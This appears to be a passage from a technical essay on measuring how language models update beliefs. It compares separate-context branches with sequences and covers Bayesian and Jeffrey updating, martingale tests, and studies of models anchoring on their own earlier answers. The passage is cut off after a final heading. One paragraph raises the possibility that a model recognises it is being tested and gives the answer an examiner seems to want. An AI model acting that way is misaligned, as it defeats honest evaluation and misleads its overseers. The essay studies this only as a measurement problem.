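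This relies on an assumption Holland calls unit homogeneity, which means that two units would respond identically to the same treatment. Laboratory scientists make the assumption plausible by preparing samples that look alike in every relevant way, though they can't prove it. An evaluator is in a better position, because a program can check that two case files match character for character. Someone who runs an open model on their own machine can also check that the weights are the same.

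Fresh contexts also let an evaluator ask a model one question without affecting its answer to another. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, used this to test whether models act on what they can recognise. In some of their scenarios, two observers disagree about a fact, and one has a better record of being right. The researchers asked each model which observer had the better record and, in a separate context, which observer's account it would choose. They then swapped the two records and asked again. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better record 99.5% of the time, but the swap did not change how often it chose each account. GPT-6 Sol always identified the better record and always changed its choice when the records were swapped.

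If both questions had been in one context, naming the more reliable observer might have led the Qwen model to follow that observer. This concern is realistic because when Zhang and colleagues restated facts already in the scenario, two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models began to rely more on the observers' records. A psychologist asking one person both questions would have to choose which to ask first.

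Resetting a model and running a thousand branches from the same case file gives a precise estimate for that model and that file, just as a thousand measurements of one juror would for that juror. It doesn't show how much the effects vary across models or case files. Zhang and colleagues used 500 scenarios and 13 models, with 48 independent requests per scenario for each model, so they have some basis for estimating that variation.

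### Where the reset is incomplete

A new chat doesn't always start with a fresh context. Consumer chat products may save facts from earlier conversations, or search those conversations, and add what they find to the new one. If an evaluator tests report A and then opens a new chat to test report B, the melted wiring from report A could carry over into the second test. The evaluator has to turn this memory off, along with any conversation storage in a programming interface.

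Agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, can carry information between branches in files. A coding agent might write "wiring looks like the cause" in a notes file while working on report A, then read the note when it starts on report B. Clearing the conversation doesn't delete the file, so the evaluator has to restore the whole working environment, including any databases the agent can change, from a saved copy before each branch. The evaluator may be unable to undo sent messages or changes to outside websites.

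Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, which breaks Holland's assumption of temporal stability. If an evaluator runs every A branch in March and every B branch in April, and an update in between lowers all answers by 5 points, two equally strong reports will seem to differ in effect by 5 points. Requesting a fixed, dated version helps where the provider offers one. Otherwise, the evaluator can run the branches in random order over the same period, so that an update is equally likely to affect either report, and rerun the baseline at the end to see whether it has changed.

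Because a model's answers are sampled at random, a small part of the fundamental problem remains. Many runs can show how far report A moves the average answer, but the evaluator can't know what a particular run with report A would have produced without it. Even with random sampling turned off, hosted models may give slightly different answers to the same text, because the order of the arithmetic can depend on what else the server is processing.

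A fresh context removes what the model read earlier in the evaluation but not what it learned in training. If the warehouse fire comes from a published test, the model may have learned the intended answer in training. It may also recognise that it is being tested and give the answer an examiner would seem to want, much as people in psychology experiments do. If this raises the answers in every branch by the same amount, subtracting the baseline removes the effect. But recognising a test can also change how strongly the model responds to evidence, and some reports may make the test easier to recognise than others. If the electrician's report reads like a planted clue and the guard's reads like an ordinary statement, the difference between their branches will include the effect of recognising the test.

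## What each design measures when the reasoner is perfect

Separate branches and a sequence measure different quantities, so they can give different figures for report B even if the model follows Bayes' rule exactly and the evaluator has restored every file and turned off every memory feature.

### Two likelihood ratios for one report

In a separate branch, the model reads only the case file and report B, so it multiplies its odds that an electrical fault started the fire ($H$) by B's likelihood ratio, $LR(B)=P(B\mid H)/P(B\mid \text{not }H)$.

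At the second step of a sequence, the model has already read report A, so both probabilities now depend on A as well:

$$LR(B\mid A)=\frac{P(B\mid H,A)}{P(B\mid \text{not }H,A)}.$$

The second ratio comes from applying Bayes' rule to both reports at once. The probability of two reports is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, so $P(A,B\mid H)=P(A\mid H)\,P(B\mid H,A)$, and likewise if $H$ is false. Dividing one by the other gives

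$$\text{odds after A and B}=LR(A)\times LR(B\mid A)\times\text{baseline odds}.$$

An evaluator who has run only the branches knows $LR(A)$ and $LR(B)$, and can multiply them to get the likelihood ratio for A and B together if the two are independent given the claim. This means that once we know whether the fault was electrical, learning A doesn't change the probability of B.

Reports can be independent in this sense and still tend to occur together. Suppose melted wiring is reported after 60% of electrical fires and 20% of other fires, and flickering lights are reported at the same rates. If the fire has a 50% chance of being electrical, a perfect reasoner gives a report of flickering a probability of 40%. After reading about the melted wiring, it raises that probability to 50%, because an electrical fire has become more likely. The flickering report still has a likelihood ratio of 3, so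 the two reports raise the probability of an electrical fire from 50% to 75% and then to 90%.

### Reports that repeat, overlap or complete each other

In another case, a letter from the insurer replaces the guard's report. The letter reprints the electrician's finding and adds nothing, and the insurer sends it if the electrician finds melted wiring, and only then. By itself, the letter has the same likelihood ratio as the electrician's report, 3, so the model answers 75% in both branches. In the sequence, the model answers 75% after the electrician's report and stays at 75% after the letter. Once the model has read the report, the letter is certain to arrive whatever caused the fire, so the letter's ratio is 1. Adding the two branch updates would wrongly give 90%.

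An evaluator who saw only the sequence might conclude that the model had stopped updating or had overlooked the letter. An oversight is unlikely, because the letter alone moves the model by 25 points in the branch. To test whether the model has stopped updating, the evaluator can replace the letter with the guard's report in the sequence. A perfect reasoner will then go from 75% to 90%, while a model that has stopped updating will stay at 75%.

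Evidence can also partly overlap. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a source whose reliability the reader has to estimate from its record. Suppose an inspector has been right twice and never wrong, and that every level of reliability was equally probable before that. In this model, the inspector's first finding has a likelihood ratio of 3. A second, separate finding that agrees with the first has a ratio of only 2, because both findings are less trustworthy if the inspector is unreliable. A belief that starts at 50% rises to 75% after the first finding and 85.7% after the second.

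Two reports can also be informative only in combination. Suppose the case file states that the power was off in one of the warehouse's two wings, but not which one. According to report A, it was off in the east wing, and according to report B, the fire began in the west wing. An electrical fire could start only where there was power, while any other fire was equally likely to start in either wing. Alone, each report leaves the model's probability of an electrical fire at 50%. Together they raise it to 66.7%, because an electrical fire was certain to start in the powered wing, while any other fire had a 50% chance of starting there.

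| How A and B are related | A alone | B alone | A, then B | Sum of the branch updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent given the cause | 75% | 75% | 75%, 90% | 90% |
| Two findings by one inspector | 75% | 75% | 75%, 85.7% | 90% |
| B reprints A | 75% | 75% | 75%, 75% | 90% |
| Each matters only with the other | 50% | 50% | 50%, 66.7% | 50% |

The first three rows have identical branch results, so no analysis of those branches can tell the three situations apart. The missing quantity is the interaction,

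$$\log LR(A,B)-\log LR(A)-\log LR(B),$$

which is 0 for independent reports, −1.10 for the reprint and 0.69 for the two wings. Measuring it takes a further context containing both reports, and the number of such contexts grows quickly with the number of reports.

### Whether models can tell a copy from a new observation

Huang and colleagues built sets of four matched transcripts. The first contains a single observation. The second adds reports that only relay that observation, the third adds a new observation instead, and the fourth adds the relays and then the new observation. The relays should not change a Bayesian's log-odds, and the new observation should add the same amount to the log-odds with or without the relays.

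Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, were each trained in two ways. One version learned the correct probability for individual transcripts. The other was also penalized whenever its answers broke the relations between transcripts. After eight relays, the first version drifted by 1.0 units of log-odds in Qwen and 1.1 in Phi, which is about the same as moving from 50% to 74%. The second drifted by about 0.1. Each relay included the model's own previous score, so that number, rather than the repetition, may have caused some of the drift.

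A model could also avoid drift by ignoring everything it reads. Huang and colleagues checked for this with pairs of reports that had the same author and content, where the prompt described one as a relay and the other as a new observation. The first version of each model hardly distinguished them, with slopes of 0.03 and 0.07 against the correct difference, where 1 is perfect. The penalty raised the slopes to 0.78 and 0.77. The prompts stated where every report came from, which an insurer's letter may not do.

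### Combining branches by formula

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses separate contexts to make forecasts. An agent first collects evidence about a question. The model then reads each item in its own context, with the question but without the other evidence, and rates how strongly the item supports each possible answer. A program converts these ratings into likelihoods. The starting probabilities come from historical data when available, and otherwise usually from a model call that includes no evidence.

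The model also labels the source behind each item, because multiplying the likelihoods of all the items would count every reprint as new evidence. The program groups items with a common source, keeps one from each group, and uses Bayes' rule to combine the likelihoods of the kept items with the starting probabilities. A reader can find out what an item contributed by removing it and rerunning the calculation.

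The comparison method gives the same model the same evidence in a single prompt and asks for a forecast. Most of the five models tested were small and cheap, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. With all five, LEAP did better on the main score of the FutureX forecasting benchmark, by 3.6 to 18.1 points out of 100. The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the probabilities, improved for three models and was slightly worse for the other two.

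Chen and colleagues then tested LEAP with parts removed, using a smaller set of questions. Without the grouping by source, the main score fell by 1.9 points, and the average gap between the forecasts' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.088 to 0.158. The single prompt had a gap of 0.184, so most of LEAP's advantage in calibration depended on not counting the same source twice. Without the starting probabilities, LEAP did worse than the single prompt. Giving the single prompt those same starting probabilities raised its score from 65.1 to 67.4, still below LEAP's 72.8.

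A perfect reasoner would not need LEAP, because it could read all the evidence together and account for every overlap. LEAP's formula treats two items from one source as a reprint, so it would discard the inspector's second finding. It treats items from different sources as independent, so in the two-wings example, where the model would rate both reports as neutral, the formula would return 50%. LEAP's results suggest that having these models read all the evidence at once does more harm than the formula's simplifications.

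A forecaster can also double count evidence by applying it to a base probability that already reflects it. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) have an agent calculate a base probability from a quantitative model, then assign a likelihood ratio to each further factor. The agent must first drop any factor that the base probability already reflects, and merge or discard factors that work through the same cause. If a share price already reflects last week's earnings, for example, the agent shouldn't count the earnings again. With GPT-5.4, the method lowered the Brier score from 0.134 to 0.123 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and from 0.103 to 0.087 on questions from Kalshi, compared with an agent that searched the web and weighed the evidence in prose. These gains come from the whole procedure, so they don't show how much the check for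 overlap contributed.

### Why order makes no difference to a Bayesian

The final belief of a Bayesian is the same whichever report comes first, because the joint probability of the reports can be split up either way:

$$P(A\mid H)\,P(B\mid H,A)=P(A,B\mid H)=P(B\mid H)\,P(A\mid H,B).$$

The individual steps can still change with the order. In the reprint example, whichever document comes first produces the whole update, while in the two-wings example, whichever comes second does. So if a report moves the model by 25 points in one order and not at all in the other, that difference does not by itself show a fault. Path dependence means that the final belief changes with the order or the intermediate steps even though the total evidence is the same.

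The order of the reports must carry no information of its own. *Meta-analysis of Bayesian analyses* (2019) states the result for exchangeable data, meaning data that are equally probable in any order. If position in the case file shows when things happened, moving the flickering lights from before the smoke to after it changes the evidence. Writing the times into the reports avoids this problem.

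For a perfect reasoner, a cumulative context and a running conversation also lead to the same final belief. The running conversation includes the reasoner's earlier answer of 75%, but this adds no information because it follows from text the reasoner can still read. With a carried-forward estimate, the context no longer includes report A. If the next document is the insurer's letter, the context may not show that the 75% is already based on the same finding, and a reasoner who takes the letter as new evidence will raise its estimate to 90%. This error comes from what the evaluator passed on. To get the right answer, the reasoner would also need to know how likely the letter was, given report A, if the claim were true and if it were false.

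A Bayesian who keeps this information gets the same result by updating on all the evidence at once or step by step. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, explored which of these two ways of updating a trained model more closely resembles. They studied a version of the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 that two of them, with other colleagues, had earlier trained to imitate an exact Bayesian assistant. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. It can use this to infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time.

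A language model processes each token by drawing on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, and researchers can block selected connections with a mask. The step-by-step mask let each recommendation draw only on the feedback from the round before, so information from earlier rounds had to arrive through a running summary inside the model. The one-pass mask let the last recommendation draw directly on all the earlier choices, but cut the connections between intermediate recommendations and feedback. Without a mask, the model chose the same flight as the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time. Agreement fell to 68% with the one-pass mask and 56% with the step-by-step mask. Guessing would give 33%. When the same number of tokens was blocked at random, agreement was 28 to 38%.

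The model therefore seems to work more by rereading the evidence than by keeping a running belief. Trained versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 gave the same ranking with smaller gaps. Both masks did considerable damage, so neither describes the computation well, though some of the damage may come from running a model under restrictions that were absent in training.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also shuffled the first four rounds and found no significant change in accuracy. This is consistent with order-independence but is a weak test of it, because a model could change its recommendation in many conversations and still be right equally often. A stricter test would compare the model's recommendations for each conversation with and without the shuffle.

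### When order can matter without irrationality

Bayes' rule applies when the reader becomes certain of the evidence. Often an experience only makes something more probable. An investigator might watch a blurry security recording and come away 70% sure that the lights flickered. For such cases, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed the rule

$$q(H)=\sum_i e_i\,p(H\mid E_i),$$

where the $E_i$ are the possibilities the experience bears on (here, flickering or no flickering), the $e_i$ are their new probabilities, and $p$ is the belief before the experience. The rule assumes that the experience changes nothing about how strongly each possibility supports the claim. With the earlier figures, an electrical fault is 75% likely if the lights flickered and 33.3% likely if they didn't, so the investigator's belief in it rises from 50% to 62.5%.

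A recording from a second camera then leaves the investigator only 60% sure of the flickering, which lowers the belief in an electrical fault to 58.3%. If the investigator had reached 60% first and 70% second, the final belief would be 62.5%, so the order changes the answer even though the two figures are the same.

The apparent path dependence disappears when we consider only what the investigator learned from each recording. Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* traces this explanation to letters that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap wrote to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. Carnap argued that the new probability reflects everything the person knows, including what they knew before the experience. In 1978, Hartry Field rewrote Jeffrey's rule so that the input is the change in the odds, which isolates what the experience contributed.

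The investigator started with a 40% belief in the flickering. Rising to 70% multiplies the odds by 3.5, and dropping from there to 60% multiplies them by 0.64, so the second recording was evidence against flickering. In the other order, rising from 40% to 60% multiplies the odds by 2.25, and rising again to 70% multiplies them by 1.56, so both recordings were evidence for it. If the recordings keep their factors of 3.5 and 0.64, the investigator ends at 60% in either order.

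Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, argues that the worry about order was unjustified, because identical learning means identical changes in the odds, not identical final probabilities. Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering the experiences that lead to the stated probabilities. As Cassell (2019) summarises the argument in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, reversing the order of the stated probabilities in such a case doesn't reverse the order of those experiences.

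The experiences need not concern the same fact. In an example that Wagner takes from Jeffrey, four possibilities have probabilities of 10, 20, 30 and 40%. One experience sets the combined probability of the first two to 50%, and another sets the combined probability of the first and last to 50%. In that order, the first pair ends at 48.9% and the second at 50%. In the other order, the experience about the second pair changes nothing, because that pair is already at 50%. The experience about the first pair then raises it to 50% and lowers the second to 45.2%. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in 1982 that order makes no difference exactly when neither revision, made first, would change the probabilities that the other sets.

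Daniel Garber objected to Field's version in 1980. If a recording always multiplies the odds by 3.5, someone who watches it repeatedly will become practically certain that the lights flickered. The objection works against Field's original reading, in which the number belongs to the physical stimulus. Wagner keeps the mathematics but drops that reading, so the number can describe what the person learns. A second viewing of the same recording, like the insurer's letter, teaches them little or nothing.

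Whether an evaluator should expect order to matter depends on how the evidence is worded. If the prompt tells a model to take the probability of flickering as 70%, and later to take it as 60%, a model that follows the instructions perfectly may reach a different answer when their order is reversed. If the prompt instead contains the guards' descriptions of what they saw, the model can condition on those texts, and their order should make no difference.

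Order can also matter to someone who starts with several rival probability distributions instead of one. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, studies a rule under which a person discards any distribution that gave the evidence too low a probability, compared with the distribution that gave it the highest, and applies Bayes' rule to the rest. Suppose an investigator consults two experts and keeps only the one who gave the latest report the higher probability. If report A favours the first expert and report B the second, whichever report arrives first decides which expert stays, because the other is dropped before the next report arrives. Kovach calls this a primacy effect, and only the version of the rule that never discards a distribution is sure to avoid it.

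### Averaging over every possible result

Separate branches also allow a test that needs no correct answer. Before the electrician inspects the wiring, the model can say how likely each result is. For a Bayesian, the beliefs after each possible result, weighted by those probabilities, must average to the belief beforehand:

$$\sum_e P(e)\,P(H\mid e)=\sum_e P(H,e)=P(H).$$

In the warehouse example, a perfect reasoner gives a 40% probability that the electrician will find melted wiring. Its estimate of an electrical fault is 75% in a branch where the electrician finds it and 33.3% in a branch where the wiring is intact. The weighted average is 50%, which matches its estimate before the inspection. If a model gives the same answers but treats intact wiring as no evidence, it answers 50% in the second branch and its average is 60%. The inspection would then raise its estimate on average, so the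 estimate should already have been higher.

Only one result occurs in a real investigation, so a single sequence can't supply both answers. The evaluator has to define the possible results so that exactly one must occur, write a report for each, and start every branch from the same file. The model should also make its predictions from that file.

A Bayesian must pass this test, but passing it proves fairly little. A model that answers 50% in every branch passes without updating at all. So does a model that updates in the wrong direction, answering 20% after melted wiring and 70% after intact wiring. An evaluator should also check the direction and size of the updates.

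*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applies the same property across many questions instead of many branches. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one. The Martingale Score is the slope from a regression of a reasoner's updates on its starting beliefs. If the updates average to zero whatever the starting belief, the slope should be zero. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise compared with low ones, which the paper calls belief entrenchment.

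They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept conference papers. A second model judged how strongly each reasoning step supported the claim. When the models reasoned alone, 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject had positive scores. The average scores were 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for the papers and 0.103 for the opinions. A score of 0.1 means that the gap between a belief of 80% and a belief of 40% widens by 4 points in one step of reasoning. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed reliably from zero.

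These scores come from the models' own reasoning, without new outside evidence, so they don't show how the models would respond to the electrician's report. The pooled test, unlike the branch test, also assumes that the reasoner's predictions are accurate. Otherwise its updates won't average to zero over real questions, even though they do by its own predictions. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to events that happen 90% of the time and 30% to events that happen 10% of the time. Good evidence will tend to raise the high forecasts and lower the low ones, so the forecaster will get a positive score even while following Bayes' rule perfectly.

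On forecasting questions, He et al. found that scores further from zero went with larger errors. They found no such link for the conference papers. If the models had merely started out too cautious and then reasoned towards the truth, we might expect higher scores to go with better forecasts. Errors in judging the starting beliefs can't easily explain the positive scores either, because when the judge rates a starting belief too high, the following update looks too low, which pushes the slope down.

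## How a model's own earlier answer changes its next one

A perfect reasoner that can still read the original evidence gains nothing from also seeing its own earlier answer. But a language model's earlier answer often affects its next one anyway. To measure this effect, an experimenter has to keep the evidence fixed and vary only the earlier answer, by hiding it or replacing it with a different one.

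### Hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, did this with questions about the latitude of cities. A model first chooses between two figures, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers record its choice and read its confidence from the token probabilities, rescaled to match how often the model is right. A second prompt repeats the exchange, with the model's choice either visible or replaced by "xx". It also includes an answer from an adviser, described as another language model, and states the adviser's accuracy, which ranges from 50% to 100%. The adviser's answer agrees with the model's choice, opposes it, or is replaced by "xx". The adviser doesn't exist, so the researchers can set its answer and accuracy as they like.

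Two displays, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy make 36 conditions. The main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered each of 2,000 questions once in every condition. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first choice was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. These averages combine three very different situations:

| Advice | Changed its answer, first choice hidden | Changed its answer, first choice visible |
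|---|---|---|
| Opposes the first choice | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Replaced by "xx" | about 12% | 0% |
| Agrees with the first choice | near 0% | 0% |

The 12% follows from the overall average and belongs to the baseline condition, in which the model sees neither its own answer nor the adviser's. The model has no reason to switch in this condition, so the changes come from random sampling and small differences in wording. Without the baseline, an evaluator would attribute these changes to the advice. The correction for these changes can be large. For answers that models give in only a minority of runs, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) estimates that a model with no record of its answer would switch away from it 79% of the time.

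In the baseline condition, Gemma was also overconfident when its own earlier answer was visible. When both that answer and the advice were hidden, its confidence in its first choice was almost exactly right on average. When its answer was visible and the advice was still hidden, its confidence was 21 points too high, although it had received no new information about the city.

Opposing advice had the reverse effect. With the first choice hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would, while agreeing advice moved it 1.10 times as far. The exact ratios depend on assuming that the adviser's mistakes are independent of Gemma's, which is doubtful because the prompt describes an adviser trained on the same data.

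Gemma's response to a useless adviser is harder to justify. An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-way question is guessing, and the prompt included a statement that 50% is chance. Gemma still abandoned its hidden choice more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. When the adviser was 70% accurate, the threshold was 96%. A Bayesian who starts at 90% confidence and hears the 70% accurate adviser disagree should drop to 79% and keep the same answer.

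The two errors partly cancel. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence was 30 points too low when its first choice was hidden, but only 9 points too high when that choice was visible. An evaluator who tested only conversations with the first choice visible might conclude that the model handles disagreement fairly well.

Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their earlier answers less often when they could see them, by 16.7, 15.3 and 24.5 percentage points. All these models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind current models, so the pattern is more likely than the exact figures to hold for newer ones.

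### Whether it matters whose answer it is

A model might stick to a visible answer just by copying it. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers was even and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model corrected the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and changed its own correct answer 8.8% of the time, so it was still using the question. In another test, they invented the cities and listed all 400 latitudes in the prompt. The model changed its answer 33.2% of the time when its first choice was hidden and 17.2% when it was visible, much as before. The effect therefore doesn't depend on recalling facts from training.

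The bias toward keeping a visible first answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another model of similar size and unknown accuracy. The model then changed the answer 31.3% of the time when the answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for consistency with the model's own choices.

In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) found something different with a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B. Ni gave the model four-option exam questions that it answered correctly only some of the time. After the model answered, Ni presented the question again with the sentence "Another participant says the answer is" followed by a wrong option. Some prompts first replayed the model's earlier reasoning and answer, either as its own previous turn or as another participant's worked solution.

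When the model was given wrong advice without a replay of its earlier solution, 27.6% of its previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 5.2% when it was given no advice. When its own solution was replayed alongside the wrong advice, 1.9% became wrong. The replay reduced the effect of wrong advice by 22.3 percentage points when the solution was presented as the model's own and by 22.2 points when it was presented as someone else's, after adjusting for how each replay affected answers without advice. Filler text of the same length had no detectable effect.

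These results conflict less with those of Kumaran and colleagues than they seem to. Ni replayed several sentences of reasoning, which may persuade a model regardless of who wrote them, while Kumaran and colleagues showed a single letter. Ni's closest condition to that showed another participant's answer without reasoning, but about a fifth of the outputs in that condition hit a length limit, and Ni draws no conclusion from it. We still don't know whether current models favour an answer shown without reasoning because it is their own.

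Ni also found that this stability made wrong answers harder to correct. When the first answer was wrong, a note naming the correct option fixed it 80.2% of the time without a replay but only 23.3% with one. Part of that gap appeared even without the note, since the replay also made the model less likely to correct itself. Adding a sound explanation to the note raised the two figures to 95.0% and 71.4%, so an argument could still change the model's answer when a bare assertion usually couldn't. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* reports a similar result. When researchers planted a derivation of a wrong answer in a model's earlier turn, the model corrected that answer 29 to 41 percentage points less often than when they planted the answer alone, depending on the wording of the challenge.

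When models work in groups, hiding an agent's earlier answer nearly doubles how often it gives in to a wrong majority, according to *Silent Dissent* (2026), as cited by Ni.

### Risk estimates for intensive-care patients

The models in these experiments choose between fixed options, whereas Zeng and Zhang studied numerical estimates as the evidence changed over time. They took the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator, and matched the two halves by age, sex and type of unit. At 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours after admission, a model estimated the probability that the patient would need a ventilator within the next 24 hours. For patients who did need one, the estimates stopped before ventilation began.

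The model made each estimate after the first twice, once given its previous estimate and reasons (longitudinal) and once without them (independent). For Qwen3-8B, the main model, the two estimates differed by 14.9 points on average, and the longitudinal ones averaged 9.5 points higher. Including the earlier assessment increased the absolute error in 46.2% of cases, reduced it in 30.3% and made no difference in the rest. The average error rose by 3.6 points.

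All eight models showed a rise of 0.4 to 3.6 points. They had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and some had medical training. The result was nearly the same in a second set of 2,000 patients, for whom Qwen3-8B predicted the need for drugs that support blood pressure. Error rose in 46.7% of cases and fell in 28.8%.

In these comparisons, the earlier assessment reflects the patient's condition, so its influence is hard to separate from that of the illness. Zeng and Zhang therefore held the patient's data fixed and replaced the earlier estimate with 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%, leaving the reasons blank. Each extra 10 points in the supplied estimate raised the new one by about 3 points. Changing the supplied estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26.2 points for ventilation and 24.5 points for the blood-pressure drugs.

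The paper also reports that an extreme estimate on the wrong side of the eventual outcome produced 26.2 points more error than one on the right side. This is the same result measured as error, because raising the new estimate by 26 points adds 26 points of error for a patient who didn't need a ventilator, and lowering it by 26 points adds the same amount for a patient who did.

Zeng and Zhang tried two prompts to weaken the pull of the model's earlier estimate, but neither reduced the error. One told the model to assess the current data before looking at the earlier estimate, and the other told it that the earlier estimate might be wrong or out of date. Each reduced the pull by less than 1.5 points, and the second slightly increased the error. They also tried keeping the longitudinal estimate only when several breathing measurements had changed in the direction of the revision. This removed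 most of the extra error, but it kept the longitudinal estimate in only 5.6% of cases and was no more accurate than leaving out the earlier assessment.

### Holding the earlier answer fixed and changing the evidence

Zeng and Zhang also ran the opposite experiment with Qwen3-8B. They kept the patient's history and the model's earlier assessment fixed, and varied the new evidence across eight branches. In six of them, the patient's breathing got worse or better by a small, medium or large amount. A large change meant 14 breaths a minute, 7 percentage points of blood oxygen and 4 litres a minute of supplementary oxygen. The experiment covered 4,545 points in the patients' records, and the table gives the average change in estimated risk.

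| Size of the change | Breathing gets worse | Breathing gets better |
|---|---|---|
| Small | +16.4 points | −11.7 points |
| Medium | +30.9 points | −18.7 points |
| Large | +45.2 points | −25.6 points |

The other two branches were controls. The model received the previous measurements again in the redundant branch and a message that there were no new measurements in the neutral one. It changed its estimate by an average of 0.7 points in the redundant branch and not at all in the neutral one. Its large revisions in the non-control branches were therefore responses to the measurements and not just to extra text.

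The model's earlier estimate was visible in the controls and the model could simply repeat it, so the controls don't show that it had a stable view of the patient. Kumaran and colleagues similarly found that Gemma never changed a visible answer without opposing advice, but changed a hidden one about 12% of the time. Rerunning the neutral branch with the earlier estimate removed would help distinguish a stable view from a repeated answer.

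The model also responded more strongly to bad news than to good news. Part of this difference comes from where the estimates started, since a patient at 20% has more room to go up than down. After Zeng and Zhang corrected for this, the model still responded more strongly to bad news when the changes were medium or large, but slightly more strongly to good news when they were small.

The asymmetry isn't necessarily a mistake. Bayes' rule requires equal updates in log-odds only when the evidence is equally strong in both directions, and a 7-point fall in blood oxygen may not be as informative as a 7-point rise. The changes also weren't always equal, because the researchers kept every measurement within physiological limits. A patient at 97% can lose 7 points of blood oxygen but gain only 3. To call the larger response excessive, we would need to know how often patients with each set of measurements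 later needed a ventilator.

### When relying on an earlier answer is an error

An earlier estimate can carry information about evidence that is no longer in view, and it deserves more weight the less a reader knows otherwise. An investigator who has lost the electrician's report but wrote down "75%" after reading it should use that number. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gives an extreme example. It tests how far a number in the prompt, called an anchor, pulls the estimates of the open model gpt-oss-120B. A score of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the model repeated it. The median score was 0 for general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 for invented quantities. People typically score about 0.49. The paper notes that adopting the anchor for an invented quantity is arguably rational, because the model had no other information about it.

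How the prompt describes an earlier judgment also affects the next one. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models gave a piece of work lower marks when the prompt included low marks that were random but presented as genuine marks from an earlier evaluation. The models' judgments were therefore not independent of those marks, but a human examiner who trusted the same prompt might also have lowered the mark.

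The 21-point rise in Gemma's confidence is the strongest case for an error. Gemma answered without writing out any reasoning, so its choice was a random draw from probabilities it could recompute from the same question. If those probabilities favour one latitude by 77 to 23, an earlier draw of that latitude is no evidence that it is correct. The effect was just as large for the invented cities, where the prompt contained everything needed to answer, which supports this interpretation.

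The same argument doesn't work for o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers. Its second prompt included the earlier answer but not the reasoning, so the answer summarised work that was no longer available to the model. Some reluctance to change it is sensible, but the experiment can't show how much. Ni's replay does include the reasoning, which raises a different difficulty. A model could reasonably keep an answer that comes with a worked solution when an unknown participant merely asserts another, even if the solution turns out to be wrong.

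For the intensive-care patients, the earlier assessment could add little evidence that the independent version lacked. The independent version already summarised the previous 24 hours, and the last assessment came 24 hours after admission, so the summary covered the whole stay up to that point. The summary left out some detail, since it gave only the latest, lowest, highest and median value of each measurement, but the earlier assessment was based on similar summaries.

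Accuracy is a more direct test, because if the model was right to rely on its earlier assessment, its predictions should have improved. They didn't, but the evidence that the earlier assessment made them worse is weaker than it appears from the error counts. At least half of the estimates were for patients who never needed a ventilator, and for them any increase in the estimate adds error. If 69% of the outcomes were negative, raising every estimate by 9.5 points would produce the whole 3.6-point increase in average error. The extra error could therefore come from a general upward shift rather than misplaced trust in particular estimates. The longitudinal prompt also asked the model to decide whether to keep or revise its assessment, so including the earlier assessment wasn't the only difference between the two prompts.

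Absolute error is a poor way to score probabilities because it can favor a wrong forecast over a correct one. If a patient has a 30% risk of needing a ventilator, a forecast of 10% has an expected error of 34 points, while the correct forecast of 30% has an expected error of 42, because most such patients won't need one. The Brier score doesn't have this defect, and it rose only from 0.281 to 0.284. Always answering 50% would have scored better, at 0.25, so Qwen3-8B had little skill at this task with or without its earlier assessment.

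The experiment with supplied estimates avoids these problems because its five prompts differ only in one number. It shows that the number affects the next answer, but not that the effect is too large, because the prompt presented the number as the model's own assessment and gave no sign that the researchers had made it up. The model's real earlier estimates would provide a better standard. An analyst could measure how much weight they should get when predicting the outcome alongside the independent estimate, then compare that weight with the 3 points in 10 that the model gave them.

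Logic problems have known correct answers, so errors are easy to identify. The benchmark *DERELAB* (2026) includes conversations about rules that hold unless an exception applies, in which new information sometimes changes the correct answer. When it did, GPT-5.1 kept its first prediction 43% of the time and GPT-5-mini 2%. On problems about inherited properties, GPT-5.1 did so only 5% of the time. We can't tell whether seeing its first answer caused the model to make these errors or it would have misjudged the exception anyway. Hiding the first answer, as Kumaran and colleagues did, would show which explanation is right.

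### Asking for a baseline changes the update

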